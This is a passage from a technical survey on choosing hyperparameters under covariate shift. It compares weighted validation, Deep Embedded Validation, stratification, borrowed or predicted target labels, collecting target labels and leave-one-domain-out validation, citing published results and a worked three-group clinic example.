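Images and text have so many input variables that a classifier can often separate source from target almost perfectly, which makes the ratios extreme. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead estimates the ratios from a network's internal features. The paper is about domain adaptation, in which training uses unlabelled target inputs as well as labelled source data. Many such methods train the network to produce features that look alike in both populations, which makes the density ratios of those features less extreme.

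Deep Embedded Validation scores each candidate model separately. It runs the model on the training, validation and target inputs and records the features. It then trains a small classifier to distinguish the training features from the target features, and uses the classifier's outputs on the validation examples to compute the weights. The score is the weighted validation loss with the control variate correction. Its variance has an upper bound that grows with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different the two feature distributions are.

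The table gives the percentage accuracy on target images of the models each method selected. The weighted validation in the second column used features from the same pretrained network for every candidate.

| Task | Source validation | Weighted validation | Deep Embedded Validation | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated images to photographs (VisDA) | 66.36 | 54.72 | 72.42 | 72.55 |
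| Office objects from three image sources (Office-31) | 82.58 | 83.69 | 87.75 | 88.16 |
| Digits from three collections | 85.18 | – | 94.22 | 94.50 |

On VisDA, the weights computed from pretrained features were so unstable that weighted validation chose a model nearly 12 points worse than the one ordinary validation chose. The model chosen by Deep Embedded Validation scored within 0.13 points of the one chosen using the target labels. Without the control variate, the chosen model scored 70.22%, so most of the improvement came from the adapted features.

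You et al. state that the estimate remains unbiased in the feature space, but this needs a further assumption. The proof for weighted validation requires the expected loss at a given input to be the same in both populations. When features replace inputs, the expected loss at given *features* must be the same, and covariate shift in the original inputs doesn't guarantee that. Suppose that setting A produces features that carry no information about age, so their distribution is the same in the city clinics and at the new clinic. Every weight is then 1, and A's score is its source error of 0.170 instead of 0.330. If B's features keep the age difference, B gets its correct score of 0.248, and A is wrongly selected. A method that trains features to have the same distribution in both populations may therefore remove the differences that the weights need to correct for.

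### Tuning the ratio estimator

The weighting methods described so far all depend on the ratios, and the methods used to estimate them have their own hyperparameters. A classifier has a regularisation strength, and kernel methods, which build the ratio from smooth bumps centred on data points, have a bandwidth that sets the width of the bumps. Kouw and colleagues point out that finding the best bandwidth would itself require cross-validation, and conclude that such estimators do not suit a cross-validation procedure. In their experiments, they set the bandwidth by a rule of thumb, using the average distance from source points to their five nearest target neighbours.

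The regress does end, because estimating a ratio needs no labels and inputs are available from both populations. We can judge a source-or-target classifier by its log loss on held-out inputs from the pool. The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), one of the estimators that Kimura and Hino list, minimises the divergence between the target density and the source density multiplied by the estimated ratio ŵ. Only one part of that divergence depends on ŵ, namely the average of log ŵ(x) over the target, which should be as large as possible while ŵ averages 1 on the source. Least-squares importance fitting minimises the squared error of the ratio on the source, which equals

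E_source[ŵ²] − 2 · E_target[ŵ] + a constant.

Held-out inputs suffice to estimate either criterion.

These criteria measure how well the ratio fits, which is only loosely related to how well it ranks candidates. In the three-group example, a classifier that gives old patients a score of 0.87 instead of 0.83 raises their weight from 5 to 6.7. Its average log loss rises by less than 0.002, from about 0.568, so the mistake would be hard to detect by validating the classifier. B's apparent lead would grow from 0.082 to 0.099. B would still be chosen, but an error in the other direction could change the choice if the candidates were closer. A sensible check is to repeat the selection with several ratio estimators that fit about equally well and see whether the same candidate wins.

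Kimura and Hino also warn that ratio estimates become much less accurate when the two populations are very different. They describe telescoping, which builds a chain of intermediate data sets between source and target, estimates the ratio for each small step, and multiplies the results. Telescoping makes each ratio easier to estimate but doesn't reduce the variance that large true ratios cause.

### Stratifying on the propensity score

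StratLearn, a method from Autenrieth and colleagues, falls between matching and weighting. It uses the propensity score only to divide the pooled source and target data into five groups of equal size, called strata. It then trains a separate model on the source examples in each stratum and uses that model for the target examples in the same stratum. Hyperparameters are chosen by ordinary cross-validation within each stratum. Autenrieth and colleagues chose five strata because of evidence from 1968 that five remove at least 90% of the bias for many continuous distributions.

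Small errors in extreme scores usually have no effect, because the example stays in the same stratum. Tuning each stratum separately also means that no single setting has to suit everyone. If the three age groups were the strata, StratLearn could use setting A for the young and middle-aged and setting B for the old. The target error would be 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.230, lower than B's 0.248. To choose one model for the whole target, one can instead average each candidate's loss within each stratum and combine the averages, weighted by the proportion of the target in each stratum.

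The main test concerned type Ia supernovae, exploding stars of nearly uniform brightness that astronomers use to measure distances. The simulated data had 1,102 objects of known type and 20,216 of unknown type, each with 102 features. The labelled objects were brighter and bluer than the rest, and 51% of them were type Ia, compared with 23% of the target objects.

A random forest trained without correction had an AUC of 0.902 on the target. The best version with weighted training reached 0.923, and StratLearn reached 0.958. Training on 1,102 randomly chosen labeled target objects, which would be impossible in practice, gave 0.972. Autenrieth and colleagues also tried importance-weighted cross-validation, alone and combined with weighted training, using the same hyperparameter grid as StratLearn. Both versions did worse than the best weighted training.

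The result is impressive, but most of the target had hardly any counterpart in the source. The two strata most typical of the source held 958 and 120 labelled objects. The other three contained 63% of the target (12,766 objects) but only 24 labelled objects between them. Those three also used the labelled objects from the second stratum, so the settings for most of the target were chosen using examples with clearly different propensity scores. Within the last three strata, half of the labelled objects were type Ia, compared with 14% of the target objects. StratLearn also changes both the training data and the tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better hyperparameters.

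### Averaging over weighting strengths

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a linear model at each of several exponents γ from 0 to 1 and blend the fits instead of choosing a single exponent. They choose the blend by comparing its predictions on the target inputs with those of the fully weighted fit, which is nearly unbiased but noisy. A penalty offsets the advantage a blend would otherwise gain by sharing that fit's noise.

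If the linear model is misspecified, the blend's error provably approaches that of the best possible blend as the amount of data grows. If the model is correct, a version with a growing penalty moves towards the unweighted fit. This is desirable because the weights then add only noise.

Their real data came from American birth certificates. The models predicted birth weight in kilograms, with births in 2016 as the source and births in 2024 as the target. The table shows how far each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in the same run, averaged over 1,000 runs and multiplied by 100.

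| Source births | No weighting | Full weighting | Exponent chosen by weighted cross-validation | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.117 | 1.423 | 1.100 | 1.031 |
| 100 | 0.261 | 0.349 | 0.234 | 0.217 |
| 150 | 0.113 | 0.183 | 0.105 | 0.077 |
| 200 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.070 | 0.051 |

Weighted cross-validation chose exponents that beat both extremes at every sample size, and the blend did better still. But the differences are tiny. With 200 births, the blend beat weighted cross-validation by about 0.0002 squared kilograms. The theory and tests cover only linear models with squared error, and the blend varies only the strength of weighting. Averaging over regularisation strengths or network designs would need a new criterion, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

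### Weighted selection for engineering simulations

*SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) compared weighted validation, Deep Embedded Validation and ordinary source validation on much larger models. These are neural networks that imitate slow engineering simulations of hot rolling, sheet metal forming, electric motors and heatsinks. Each network learns from simulations in one range of design parameters and must predict the results in another. The hyperparameter is the strength of the domain adaptation term in the training loss. The study took 1,508 training runs.

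No selection method was consistently best. For each of 13 pairings of a task with a network design, the paper reports the combination of adaptation method and selection method with the lowest target error. Ordinary source validation appears in six of these combinations, weighted validation in four and Deep Embedded Validation in three.

The detailed results for hot rolling show how much a bad choice can raise the target error. The table averages the normalised target error over eight combinations of two network designs and four adaptation methods. Without adaptation, the two designs had an average error of 0.28.

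| Selection method | Average target error | Combinations worse than no adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Embedded Validation | 1.15 | 7 of 8 |
| Ordinary source validation | 0.44 | 5 of 8 |
| Weighted validation | 0.34 | 4 of 8 |
| Target labels | 0.22 | 0 of 8 |

Each combination's result is a mean over only four random seeds, and many results varied widely between seeds, so the order of the middle two rows is uncertain. It is much clearer that Deep Embedded Validation failed here, whereas You et al. reported near-perfect choices with it on images.

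The benchmark is a harsh test because Setinek and colleagues divided the design parameters into source and target ranges that do not overlap. The true density ratio is therefore zero on all the source data, and the proof that weighted validation is unbiased does not apply. Deep Embedded Validation can still find overlap in the learned features, but similar features don't guarantee similar errors in a parameter range that the network was not trained on.

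## The alternative of validating on the target's own inputs

Matching and weighting both make labelled source examples resemble the target. But we already have the target inputs and can run every candidate on them. In the three-group example, we could run A and B on the records of all 1,000 patients at the new clinic, although we don't have the labels for those patients.

Using the target's own records gives the validation set the right mix of ages and of every other recorded trait. We don't have to estimate density ratios, and the size limit on matched sets doesn't apply, because no source patient has to stand in for a target patient. The difficulty is getting labels, which we can take from similar source examples, predict with a separate model, or pay to collect.

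### Borrowing labels from the nearest source examples

Portier, Truquet and Yamane (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Sampling for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give each target input the label of a source example picked at random from the k whose inputs are closest to it. A candidate's estimated target risk is then its average loss on the target inputs with these copied labels.

With n source examples, m target examples and d input variables, the error of this estimate is of order

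(k/n)^(1/d) + 1/√n + 1/√m.

The first term is a bias, because even the nearest source example differs somewhat from the target example. The middle term comes from noise in the source labels, and the last from chance in which target examples were sampled. The result requires the expected loss to change gradually as the neighbour moves away from the target example. It also requires a strict form of overlap, in which the source density stays above some minimum wherever the target occurs.

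The best choice is k = 1. A larger k helps when nearest neighbours are used to predict a single label, because averaging several noisy labels gives a steadier prediction. Here, we average over all the target examples anyway, which already removes most of the noise. Portier and colleagues prove that the variance from the source labels is of order 1/n for every k. A larger k therefore does not improve the rate, and it increases the bias by including more distant neighbours.

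The harm from the bias depends mainly on the number of input variables. With two variables, the bias shrinks as fast as the sampling noise, so four times as much source data halves it. With 20, halving it takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much.

*Convergence rate for Nearest Neighbour matching* (Viel, Truquet and Yamane, 2025) improves the bias rate to (k/n)^(2/d) for two or more inputs when the expected loss is a smooth function of the inputs and the source density has no jumps. Under these conditions, neighbours lie on all sides of a target example, and errors from opposite sides largely cancel. This fails at the edge of the data, where all the neighbours lie on one side, so the proof also requires that only a small share of the target lies near the edge. Earlier proofs of the faster rate, including Abadie and Imbens's for matching with reuse, required that none of the target lie there.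 With k = 1, the bias now shrinks at least as fast as the sampling noise for up to four inputs instead of two.

The table shows the size of the bias term for k = 1. The numbers leave out constants that depend on the problem, so only comparisons between them are meaningful.

| Source examples | 2 inputs, original rate | 20 inputs, original rate | 20 inputs, sharper rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
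| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Even at the sharper rate, a thousand times as much data only halves the bias with 20 inputs.

### Matching with reuse, seen from the target side

Borrowing labels is closely related to matching with reuse. We can count how many times we borrow each source example's label. In the three-group example, if we borrow labels only within each patient's age group, the average counts are the density ratios, as they were for matching with reuse. Portier and colleagues show that when k = 1 and the quantity being averaged depends only on the label, the estimate is exactly a source average weighted by these counts. Any one count is a poor estimate of that example's density ratio, but the errors mostly cancel in the average.

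The two methods differ in whether the record and the label come from the same patient, which matters a great deal in validation. A matched set takes a source patient's whole record, so each candidate's prediction is checked against that patient's own label. When we borrow labels, the candidate predicts from the target patient's record, and we check the prediction against someone else's label. Viel and colleagues analyse both methods and find the same rate for the bias, provided the neighbours are close on all the inputs.

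Borrowing labels can fail completely if the neighbours are close only on the propensity score. Suppose half of the old patients have a certain diagnosis, and 90% of those with it return to hospital, compared with 10% of those without it. A model that predicts from the diagnosis is wrong about 10% of old patients, and a matched set would show this. But all old patients have the same propensity score, so an old target patient could borrow the label of any old source patient. If the choice is random, the label is unrelated to the diagnosis, and the model appears to be wrong half the time. Borrowing therefore loses the propensity score's great advantage in matching, which is that it reduces many traits to one number.

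Portier and colleagues tested the estimate on a fixed model that fitted half of the source well but failed throughout the target, so its squared error was almost twice as high on the target. With ten inputs, nearest-neighbour labelling estimated the target error more accurately than all the weighting methods in the comparison, several of which sometimes did worse than no correction. The test may overstate the method's accuracy, because the label depended on only one of the ten inputs, and in a simple way. Portier and colleagues also trained models on borrowed labels, with mixed results on four standard data sets. The method had by far the lowest error on Californian house prices, but on one classification task it reached 93.3% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for the best weighting method.

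The method is also fast. With 10,000 examples it took less than a second, while one weighting method took more than 1,000 seconds. Unlike a ratio estimator, it has no bandwidth or regularisation strength to tune. Someone still has to choose the scale of each input, because measuring age in months instead of years changes which patients count as close.

### Predicting the labels with a second model

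Wang (2023), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift*, fills in the labels with a trained model. Kernel ridge regression fits flexible curves and uses a penalty λ to keep them smooth, so the task is to choose λ for the target. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the labelled source data at random into two halves.
2. Train the candidates on one half, each with a different λ.
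3. Train a labelling model on the other half, with a very small λ.
4. Predict a label for every target input with the labelling model, and select the candidate whose predictions have the smallest mean squared difference from these labels.

Wang illustrates the problem using one input variable that ranges from 0 to 1. Five-sixths of the source lies in the lower half of the range and five-sixths of the target in the upper half. The table shows the mean squared error against the true curve for three candidates trained on 250 source examples.

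| Penalty λ | Error on source | Error on target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| 0.0032 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| 0.0128 | 0.046 | 0.100 |

The middle penalty works best on the source, and the smallest works best on the target. In the upper half, where source data are sparse, the middle penalty smooths away real features of the curve. The model is correctly specified, so the best penalty differs only because data are scarce.

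Wang then trained a labelling model on another 250 source examples, with λ = 0.0002, and used it to label 500 target inputs. In the upper half of the range, the candidate selected using these labels was about as good as the one selected using the true curve. The labelling model was far too wiggly to use for prediction.

### Why the labelling model should be a poor predictor

It may seem odd to judge candidates by a model that is worse than they are. The explanation lies in which of its errors affect the comparison. Let f*(x) be the true average label at input x, and let u_i be the error in the label that the labelling model gives to target input x_i. Expanding the squares for two candidates f_A and f_B gives

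measured gap = true gap − (2/m) Σ u_i · [f_A(x_i) − f_B(x_i)].

The gaps here are A's mean squared error minus B's, measured against the predicted labels on the left and against f* on the right. Label errors matter only to the extent that they align with the difference between the candidates' predictions. Errors that are too high at one input and too low at the next mostly cancel in the sum, but systematic errors do not. If the labels are too low wherever B predicts higher values than A, they favour A, however many target inputs we have.

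A model used for prediction should balance random error against bias, but one used for labelling should have less bias, even if its random error is higher. Wang calls such a labelling model undersmoothed. For the kind of curve in the example, with inputs spread evenly over the range, the best penalty for prediction shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the number of examples, while Wang sets the labelling penalty in proportion to 1/n. With 1,000 examples, these penalties are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Choosing k = 1 for nearest-neighbour labelling also reduces bias but increases random error.

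Wang's bound for J candidates makes the asymmetry precise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error of chosen candidate ≤ error of best candidate + 2 · bias + c · V · √(log(J/δ)/m).

The errors are root mean squared distances from f* on the target inputs, the bias is the root mean squared bias of the labels, c is a constant, and V measures the labels' random error. More target inputs shrink the last term but not the bias. V also accounts for correlated random errors. If the labelling model's labels are too high at every target input, V is large and the extra inputs don't help.

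For kernel ridge regression, Wang turns this into a guarantee about the whole procedure. Up to logarithmic factors, imperfect labels add at most an amount of order 1/n_eff + 1/m to the mean squared error of the chosen candidate. Here n_eff is the number of labelled target examples that would be about as informative as the n source examples. Wang calls it an effective sample size, but it differs from the one computed from weights in the previous section. If no density ratio exceeds B, n_eff is at least n/B. In the three-group example, the largest ratio is 5, so n_eff for the 1,000 source patients is at least 200.

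The added error is usually small compared with the best candidate's own error. For curves like those in the example, the best candidate's error is of order n_eff^(−2/3), or about 0.03 when n_eff is 200, while 1/n_eff is 0.005. The procedure requires neither B nor an estimate of any density ratio. Wang also proves that one penalty chosen from source data alone cannot work for every target. For some true curves, any single penalty falls well short of the best achievable rate either for a target spread like the source or for a target concentrated at one point.

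These guarantees assume covariate shift and a true curve that the method can represent. They also compare the chosen candidate only with others trained on the same half of the data. In the three-group example, an even split would leave about 50 old patients for training the candidates, the same number that holding out a matched set of 100 would leave.

### Yes-or-no labels and counts

*Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (Weill and Wang, 2026) extends the procedure to generalised linear models, which include logistic regression for yes-or-no labels and Poisson regression for counts. The steps and the form of the guarantee stay the same, but the proof requires stronger conditions on the kernel.

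With yes-or-no labels, the labelling model should supply probabilities rather than definite answers. Suppose a patient's true probability of readmission is 0.6. A candidate model that predicts 0.6 has an expected log loss of 0.67, and one that predicts 0.99 has an expected log loss of 1.85. If we round the label up to "yes", their losses become 0.51 and 0.01, and validation selects the overconfident candidate.

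Weill and Wang varied the labelling penalty in a simulation with 16,000 source examples. The chosen candidate's log loss exceeded the lowest possible value by 0.012 when the penalty was 10⁻⁶, 0.011 at 10⁻⁵, 0.020 at 10⁻⁴ and 0.114 at 10⁻³. The penalty therefore needs to be small, but its exact value matters little. They recommend using the smallest penalty on the list of candidates, which needs no target labels.

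Their most extreme simulation had 32,000 source examples, but only about 38 of them lay in the half of the range that held nearly all of the target. Ordinary validation chose candidates with an average excess loss of 0.136, compared with 0.043 when using predicted labels and 0.027 when using the true probabilities.

They also used real data on 900 raisins of two varieties, with seven measurements each. They moved raisins into the target with a probability that depended on one measurement, which guarantees covariate shift. The table shows the average log loss over 100 repetitions.

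| Method | Log loss on target | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation | 0.502 | 0.463–0.541 |
| Weighting with KLIEP, weighted cross-validation | 0.478 | 0.438–0.518 |
| Weighting with kernel mean matching, weighted cross-validation | 0.469 | 0.442–0.496 |
| Predicted labels | 0.428 | 0.412–0.444 |
| True target labels | 0.373 | 0.361–0.385 |

Selecting with predicted labels closed 57% of the gap between ordinary validation and selection with true labels, while the better weighting method closed 26%. Because the data set was small, Weill and Wang averaged the selection scores over repeated two-way splits and then refitted each method's chosen model on all the source data. The theory doesn't cover this refitting.

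### When the labelling model and a candidate share mistakes

Predicted labels can favour a candidate because it makes the same mistakes as the labelling model. Suppose the labelling model gives definite yes-or-no labels and is wrong about 20% of the target patients. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of A and B, A's predictions differ from the labels for 39.8% of patients and B's for 34.9%. B's lead shrinks from 0.082 to 0.049, but B is still selected. If A is instead wrong about all of the same 20%, while B's mistakes remain unrelated, A's predictions differ from the labels for only 13% of patients, compared with 34.9% for B, and A is selected.

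If a candidate has error e, the labelling model has error r, and both are wrong on a share s of the cases, the candidate disagrees with the labels on a share e + r − 2s. A is therefore selected over B once its s exceeds B's by more than 0.041, half the amount by which A's true error exceeds B's.

This could easily happen in practice. If we tuned the labelling model by ordinary validation, it would use setting A and would probably fail on many of the same old patients as A. Training it on separate data keeps it from sharing any one candidate's chance errors, but not the systematic ones. The same problem arises if no model in the family can represent the truth. Suppose every candidate is a straight line and the true relation is a curve. The labels from a straight-line labelling model then fall roughly on the line that fits the source, and the procedure selects the candidate closest to that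 line. A more flexible type of model for the labels would reduce this bias, but Wang's guarantee for the full procedure wouldn't cover that combination of models.

Weill and Wang acknowledge that undersmoothing can't remove errors caused by a change in the relation between inputs and labels. They tested the procedure on detecting tumours in tissue images from different hospitals, where such a change is plausible because scanners and stains differ. The source was labelled images from three hospitals, and the target was a fourth hospital. The only setting to choose was when to stop training a large image network.

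| Run | Log loss, ordinary validation | Log loss, predicted labels | Log loss, true target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 1.08 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

Validating on predicted labels led to a much better choice than ordinary validation in every run. But in two of the three runs, the chosen network's log loss was no better than 0.69, the loss of a model that gives every image a probability of 50%. A network with such a loss can still classify well if it is badly overconfident, but its probabilities would be of little use. Validating on true target labels would have led to a far better stopping point in those two runs.

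### Collecting true labels

The simplest way to get true labels is to collect them, and staff at the new clinic might only have to wait a month to see who returns. A random sample of labelled target patients gives an unbiased estimate of the target risk without assuming covariate shift, overlap or a good labelling model. On this view, even a small sample is more useful than any correction to source data.

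How small the sample can be depends on how often the candidates differ. Suppose two candidates differ in correctness on 10% of cases and one is 2 percentage points more accurate. It must then be right on 6% of cases where the other is wrong, and wrong on 4% where the other is right. Score each case +1, −1 or 0 accordingly. The scores have a mean of 0.02 and a variance of about 0.10. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% level, we need

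(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 1,960 labelled cases.

Testing both candidates on the same cases greatly reduces the number of cases needed. With a separate sample for each, and accuracies of 80% and 82%, we would need about 6,000 cases per candidate. Halving the gap to 1 point, with the same rate of disagreement between the candidates, quadruples the number of cases needed.

The gap between A and B in the three-group example is larger, at 8.2 points, so the same test would need fewer labels. It would need about 450 if their mistakes are independent within each age group, and about 130 if the better model in each group is wrong only where the other is also wrong.

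Choosing a setting also takes fewer labels than proving that two settings differ. With 200 labelled cases, we would pick the worse of the two candidates that differ by 2 points about 19% of the time, and with 500 about 8%. A wrong choice lowers accuracy by only 2 points, so the average regret with 200 labels is less than half a point.

We can reduce the number of labels further by comparing the candidates' predictions first. With yes-or-no labels, two candidates that make the same prediction are either both right or both wrong, so we only need labels for the cases on which they disagree. In the example with a 2-point gap, that is about 196 of the 1,960. The reduction is smaller when there are many candidates, because at least two of them will disagree on more of the cases. We also can't use labels for disagreements alone to estimate how accurate either candidate is overall, or to tell whether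 the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

### Labels for validation or for training

The main objection to collecting labels for validation is that they might be more useful for training. A random sample of 450 target patients would include about 225 old ones, more than twice as many as the whole source contains. Adding the sample to the training data might improve both A and B by more than the difference between the two models.

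*Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018) studies when target labels help training. It measures the difficulty of a shift by an exponent γ. Within a small distance r of typical target inputs, the source's share of examples may be as small as about r^γ times the target's share. If the density ratio is bounded, γ is 0, and target labels must far outnumber source labels before they improve the rate at which the error shrinks. If the target includes inputs that never occur in the source, γ is infinite and source labels contribute little. The paper's lower bounds apply even to someone who knows both input distributions exactly, so more unlabelled data can't replace the missing labels.

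This seems to favour validation when overlap is good and training when it is poor, but the results concern rates and ignore constant factors. In the three-group example, γ is 0 because the density ratio never exceeds 5, yet more than tripling the number of old patients would surely help a model that struggles with them.

The conflict between the two uses is also smaller than the objection implies. After choosing a setting, we can retrain with the validation labels included, although the best setting for the smaller training set may not be the best for the larger one. Cross-validation on the target sample would use every label for both purposes from the start. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of the two uses for a fixed number of labels.

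If the labels are for training, choosing the cases carefully can reduce the number needed. In *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization*, Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues (2026) select the case whose label they expect to most improve a stated goal, such as the loss on a set of unlabelled target inputs. Retraining the model for every possible case would take too long, so they approximate the effect from three quantities: the direction in which the model's parameters should move to improve the goal, the direction in which the new case would move them, and how tightly the existing data constrain them. In their experiments on images and text, this method needed substantially fewer labels to reach a given performance than methods that select the cases a model is least certain about.

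Cases chosen this way are not a random sample of the target, so a candidate's average loss on them can be far from its target risk. Anyone who wants labels for both purposes should set aside a random sample for validation, or select cases with known probabilities and weight them to compensate.

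## The alternative of validating on source data without imitating the target

Matching, weighting and predicted labels all require a sample of target inputs before tuning starts, which is often unavailable. A hospital group may want a single model for clinics it has not opened yet, or a company may sell the same model to customers whose records it will never see. The developer then has only labelled source data for choosing hyperparameters.

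Some researchers would leave the target out of validation even when its inputs are available, because corrections add noise. On the VisDA image task, for example, weighted validation chose a much worse model than ordinary validation. *Simplifying and Stabilizing Model Selection in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* reports that existing selection methods for domain adaptation are often unstable and sometimes pick the worst hyperparameters. Its proposed method still uses predictions for target inputs, so its criticism applies to particular methods rather than to any use of the target.

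A second argument is that models that do well on the source often do well elsewhere. If so, ordinary validation may already rank the candidates nearly correctly, and a noisy correction could make the ranking worse.

### Plain source validation in DomainBed

The best-known evidence comes from domain generalisation, a field in which the training data come from several groups, called domains, and the model must work in a domain missing from training. The domains might be hospitals, camera locations or styles of picture. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, complained that papers in this field tuned their models inconsistently. Some did not explain how they chose hyperparameters, so they might have used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite called DomainBed and compared three selection rules:

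1. Training-domain validation holds out a random 20% of each source domain, pools these examples and picks the setting with the highest accuracy on them. This is plain source validation.
2. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains each setting several times, leaving out a different source domain each time. It picks the setting with the highest average accuracy on the missing domains and retrains it on all of them.
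3. Test-domain validation picks the setting using labelled target examples. It shows how much better selection could be, but nobody without target labels can use it.

They applied the rules to seven image data sets and fourteen training methods, with 20 random settings for each method and target domain. They repeated everything three times, training 58,000 models in total. One method was ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on the pooled source data. The other thirteen were popular methods from the field. Of these, CORAL, which makes the network's features have similar means and correlations in every domain, had the highest average accuracy.

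| Selection rule | Ordinary training, average target accuracy (%) | CORAL, average target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain source validation | 66.6 | 67.5 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.2 | 65.0 |
| Target labels | 68.7 | 69.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no specialised method beat well-tuned ordinary training by more than one point. This holds for the first and last rows, but CORAL led by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. They found none of the improvements statistically significant.

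For ordinary training, plain validation beat leave-one-domain-out validation by 3.4 points. Much of that lead comes from Colored MNIST, a set of digit images in which the link between a digit's colour and its label differs between domains, so covariate shift does not hold. Without Colored MNIST, the lead is 1.5 points.

Almost all of the average 2.1-point gap between validating on source data and choosing with target labels comes from two data sets, Colored MNIST and TerraIncognita (wildlife photographs from four camera locations). On the other five, choosing with target labels raised the accuracy of ordinary training by at most 1.2 points, so validating on source data had already found settings close to the best of the twenty.

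Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not conclude that plain validation on source data was the right way to tune. Later benchmark studies kept it partly for fairness. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses it to keep information about the target out of the comparison, but questions whether it is the best guide and describes better selection as a fundamental open problem. Benchmarks need to compare methods fairly, but that is no reason for a hospital to ignore what it knows about its new clinic.

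### When source and target accuracy rise together

In 2021, John Miller and colleagues found that target accuracy rose nearly linearly with source accuracy across models, a pattern they named "accuracy on the line". Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, cite two later studies that found similar positive correlations in tabular data, and others that found negative ones. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) draws the stricter conclusion that validation data from a different distribution cannot in general support reliable selection.

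Source accuracy may not predict target accuracy when a feature predicts the label in the source but not in the target. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reported that versions of a model with high source validation accuracy often did poorly on the target, and gave such spurious correlations as the suspected cause. A random validation split contains the same spurious correlation as the training data, so selecting on that split favors the models that rely most on the correlation.

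Rubachev and colleagues found that the amount of training data matters too. They assembled eight large tabular tasks, including weather forecasting, flight delays and bank fraud, and varied the training set from 10,000 to about ten million examples. For most tasks, the target data came from a later period than the training data. They tuned neural networks and boosted trees twice with the same training examples, first using validation examples like the training data and then using labelled examples closer to the target.

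The choice of validation set made little difference to target performance until the training set reached about a million examples. On the weather, flight-delay and cooking-time tasks, neural networks tuned on source-like data kept improving on the source as the training set grew but got worse on the target. Networks tuned on the data closer to the target generally improved or levelled off on the target. Boosted trees were less sensitive to the choice of validation set.

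Model size was one hyperparameter whose best value depended on the kind of validation set. In a separate sweep of 95,700 networks, larger networks scored better on source-like validation data, and their advantage increased with the size of the training set. On the target, networks with about 100,000 parameters were as good as any on most tasks. With plenty of data, a large network can probably learn details of the training period that help on other examples from that period but not on later ones.

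This does not contradict Cai and Ye's result in favour of a random split, because their random split also put newer examples into the training set, while Rubachev and colleagues kept the training data fixed.

Even when plain validation misses the best setting for the target, the loss in performance may be small. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) covers six searches over settings for models that outline polyps, skin lesions and breast tumours. In five, the setting with the best source validation score was beaten on at least one outside test set. But in one of the polyp searches, the learning rate chosen by source validation had the highest average score over three outside sets, at 0.757 against 0.744 for the runner-up, where 1 is a perfect outline. In the skin search, the chosen setting scored 0.002 below the best one on outside data.

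The loss of accuracy was much larger in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), where models had to recognise new combinations of familiar attributes. Plain validation usually selected better models than validation on one held-out combination, but their accuracy was still on average 9.26% below that of models chosen with target labels. Overlap fails completely in this task because the target combinations never occur in the source.

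### Holding out whole groups

Random splits test a model only on groups it has already seen. Leave-one-domain-out validation measures how well a hyperparameter setting does on a group that was missing from training, which is closer to what will happen at deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that it assumes the source domains and the target are all drawn from one larger population of domains. If a hospital group has records from ten clinics and the eleventh is of the same general kind, the average result from leaving out each of the ten in turn is a reasonable forecast for the eleventh.

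*Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation* (Tan, Jin and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to detecting equipment faults. A detector learns from known types of fault but must also detect types it has never seen. With ordinary cross-validation, every known type appears in both training and validation, so a model that merely memorises the known types can score well. Tan and colleagues instead left out one type at a time and kept the settings that still detected it. They report substantial improvements in detecting unseen faults in a power network, a building's chiller and an air-handling unit. The held-out faults differ from the training data in the same way as future faults will, since both are of new types.

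In the three-group example, we could treat each age group as a domain. If the models kept the same error rates on a group missing from training, the average error would be 0.267 for A and 0.227 for B, and we would choose B. This is the right choice for the new clinic, but the rule weights the groups equally whatever the target's age mix, so it would also choose B for the slightly older target discussed earlier, where A is better.

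Leaving out a group also changes the training problem. A setting chosen because it works well with two source domains may not be the best with three. Napoli and White (2024), in *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift*, measured the effect of missing domains by using target labels to choose among models trained on different splits. Average target accuracy was 80.1% when the training data came from a random split and 76.9% when a whole domain was missing. They suggest that this explains why leave-one-domain-out validation did badly in DomainBed. But DomainBed retrains the model with the chosen setting on all source domains, so the only harm to the final models should have come from tuning the setting on less varied data.

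Validation scores can also be unreliable when groups are small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) selected hyperparameters by average accuracy over groups, and in most of the data sets the smallest groups had only two examples each. A long search can find a model that gets both examples right by luck, and the validation score was sometimes misleading about which hyperparameters were best.

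### A staged test of leave-one-domain-out validation

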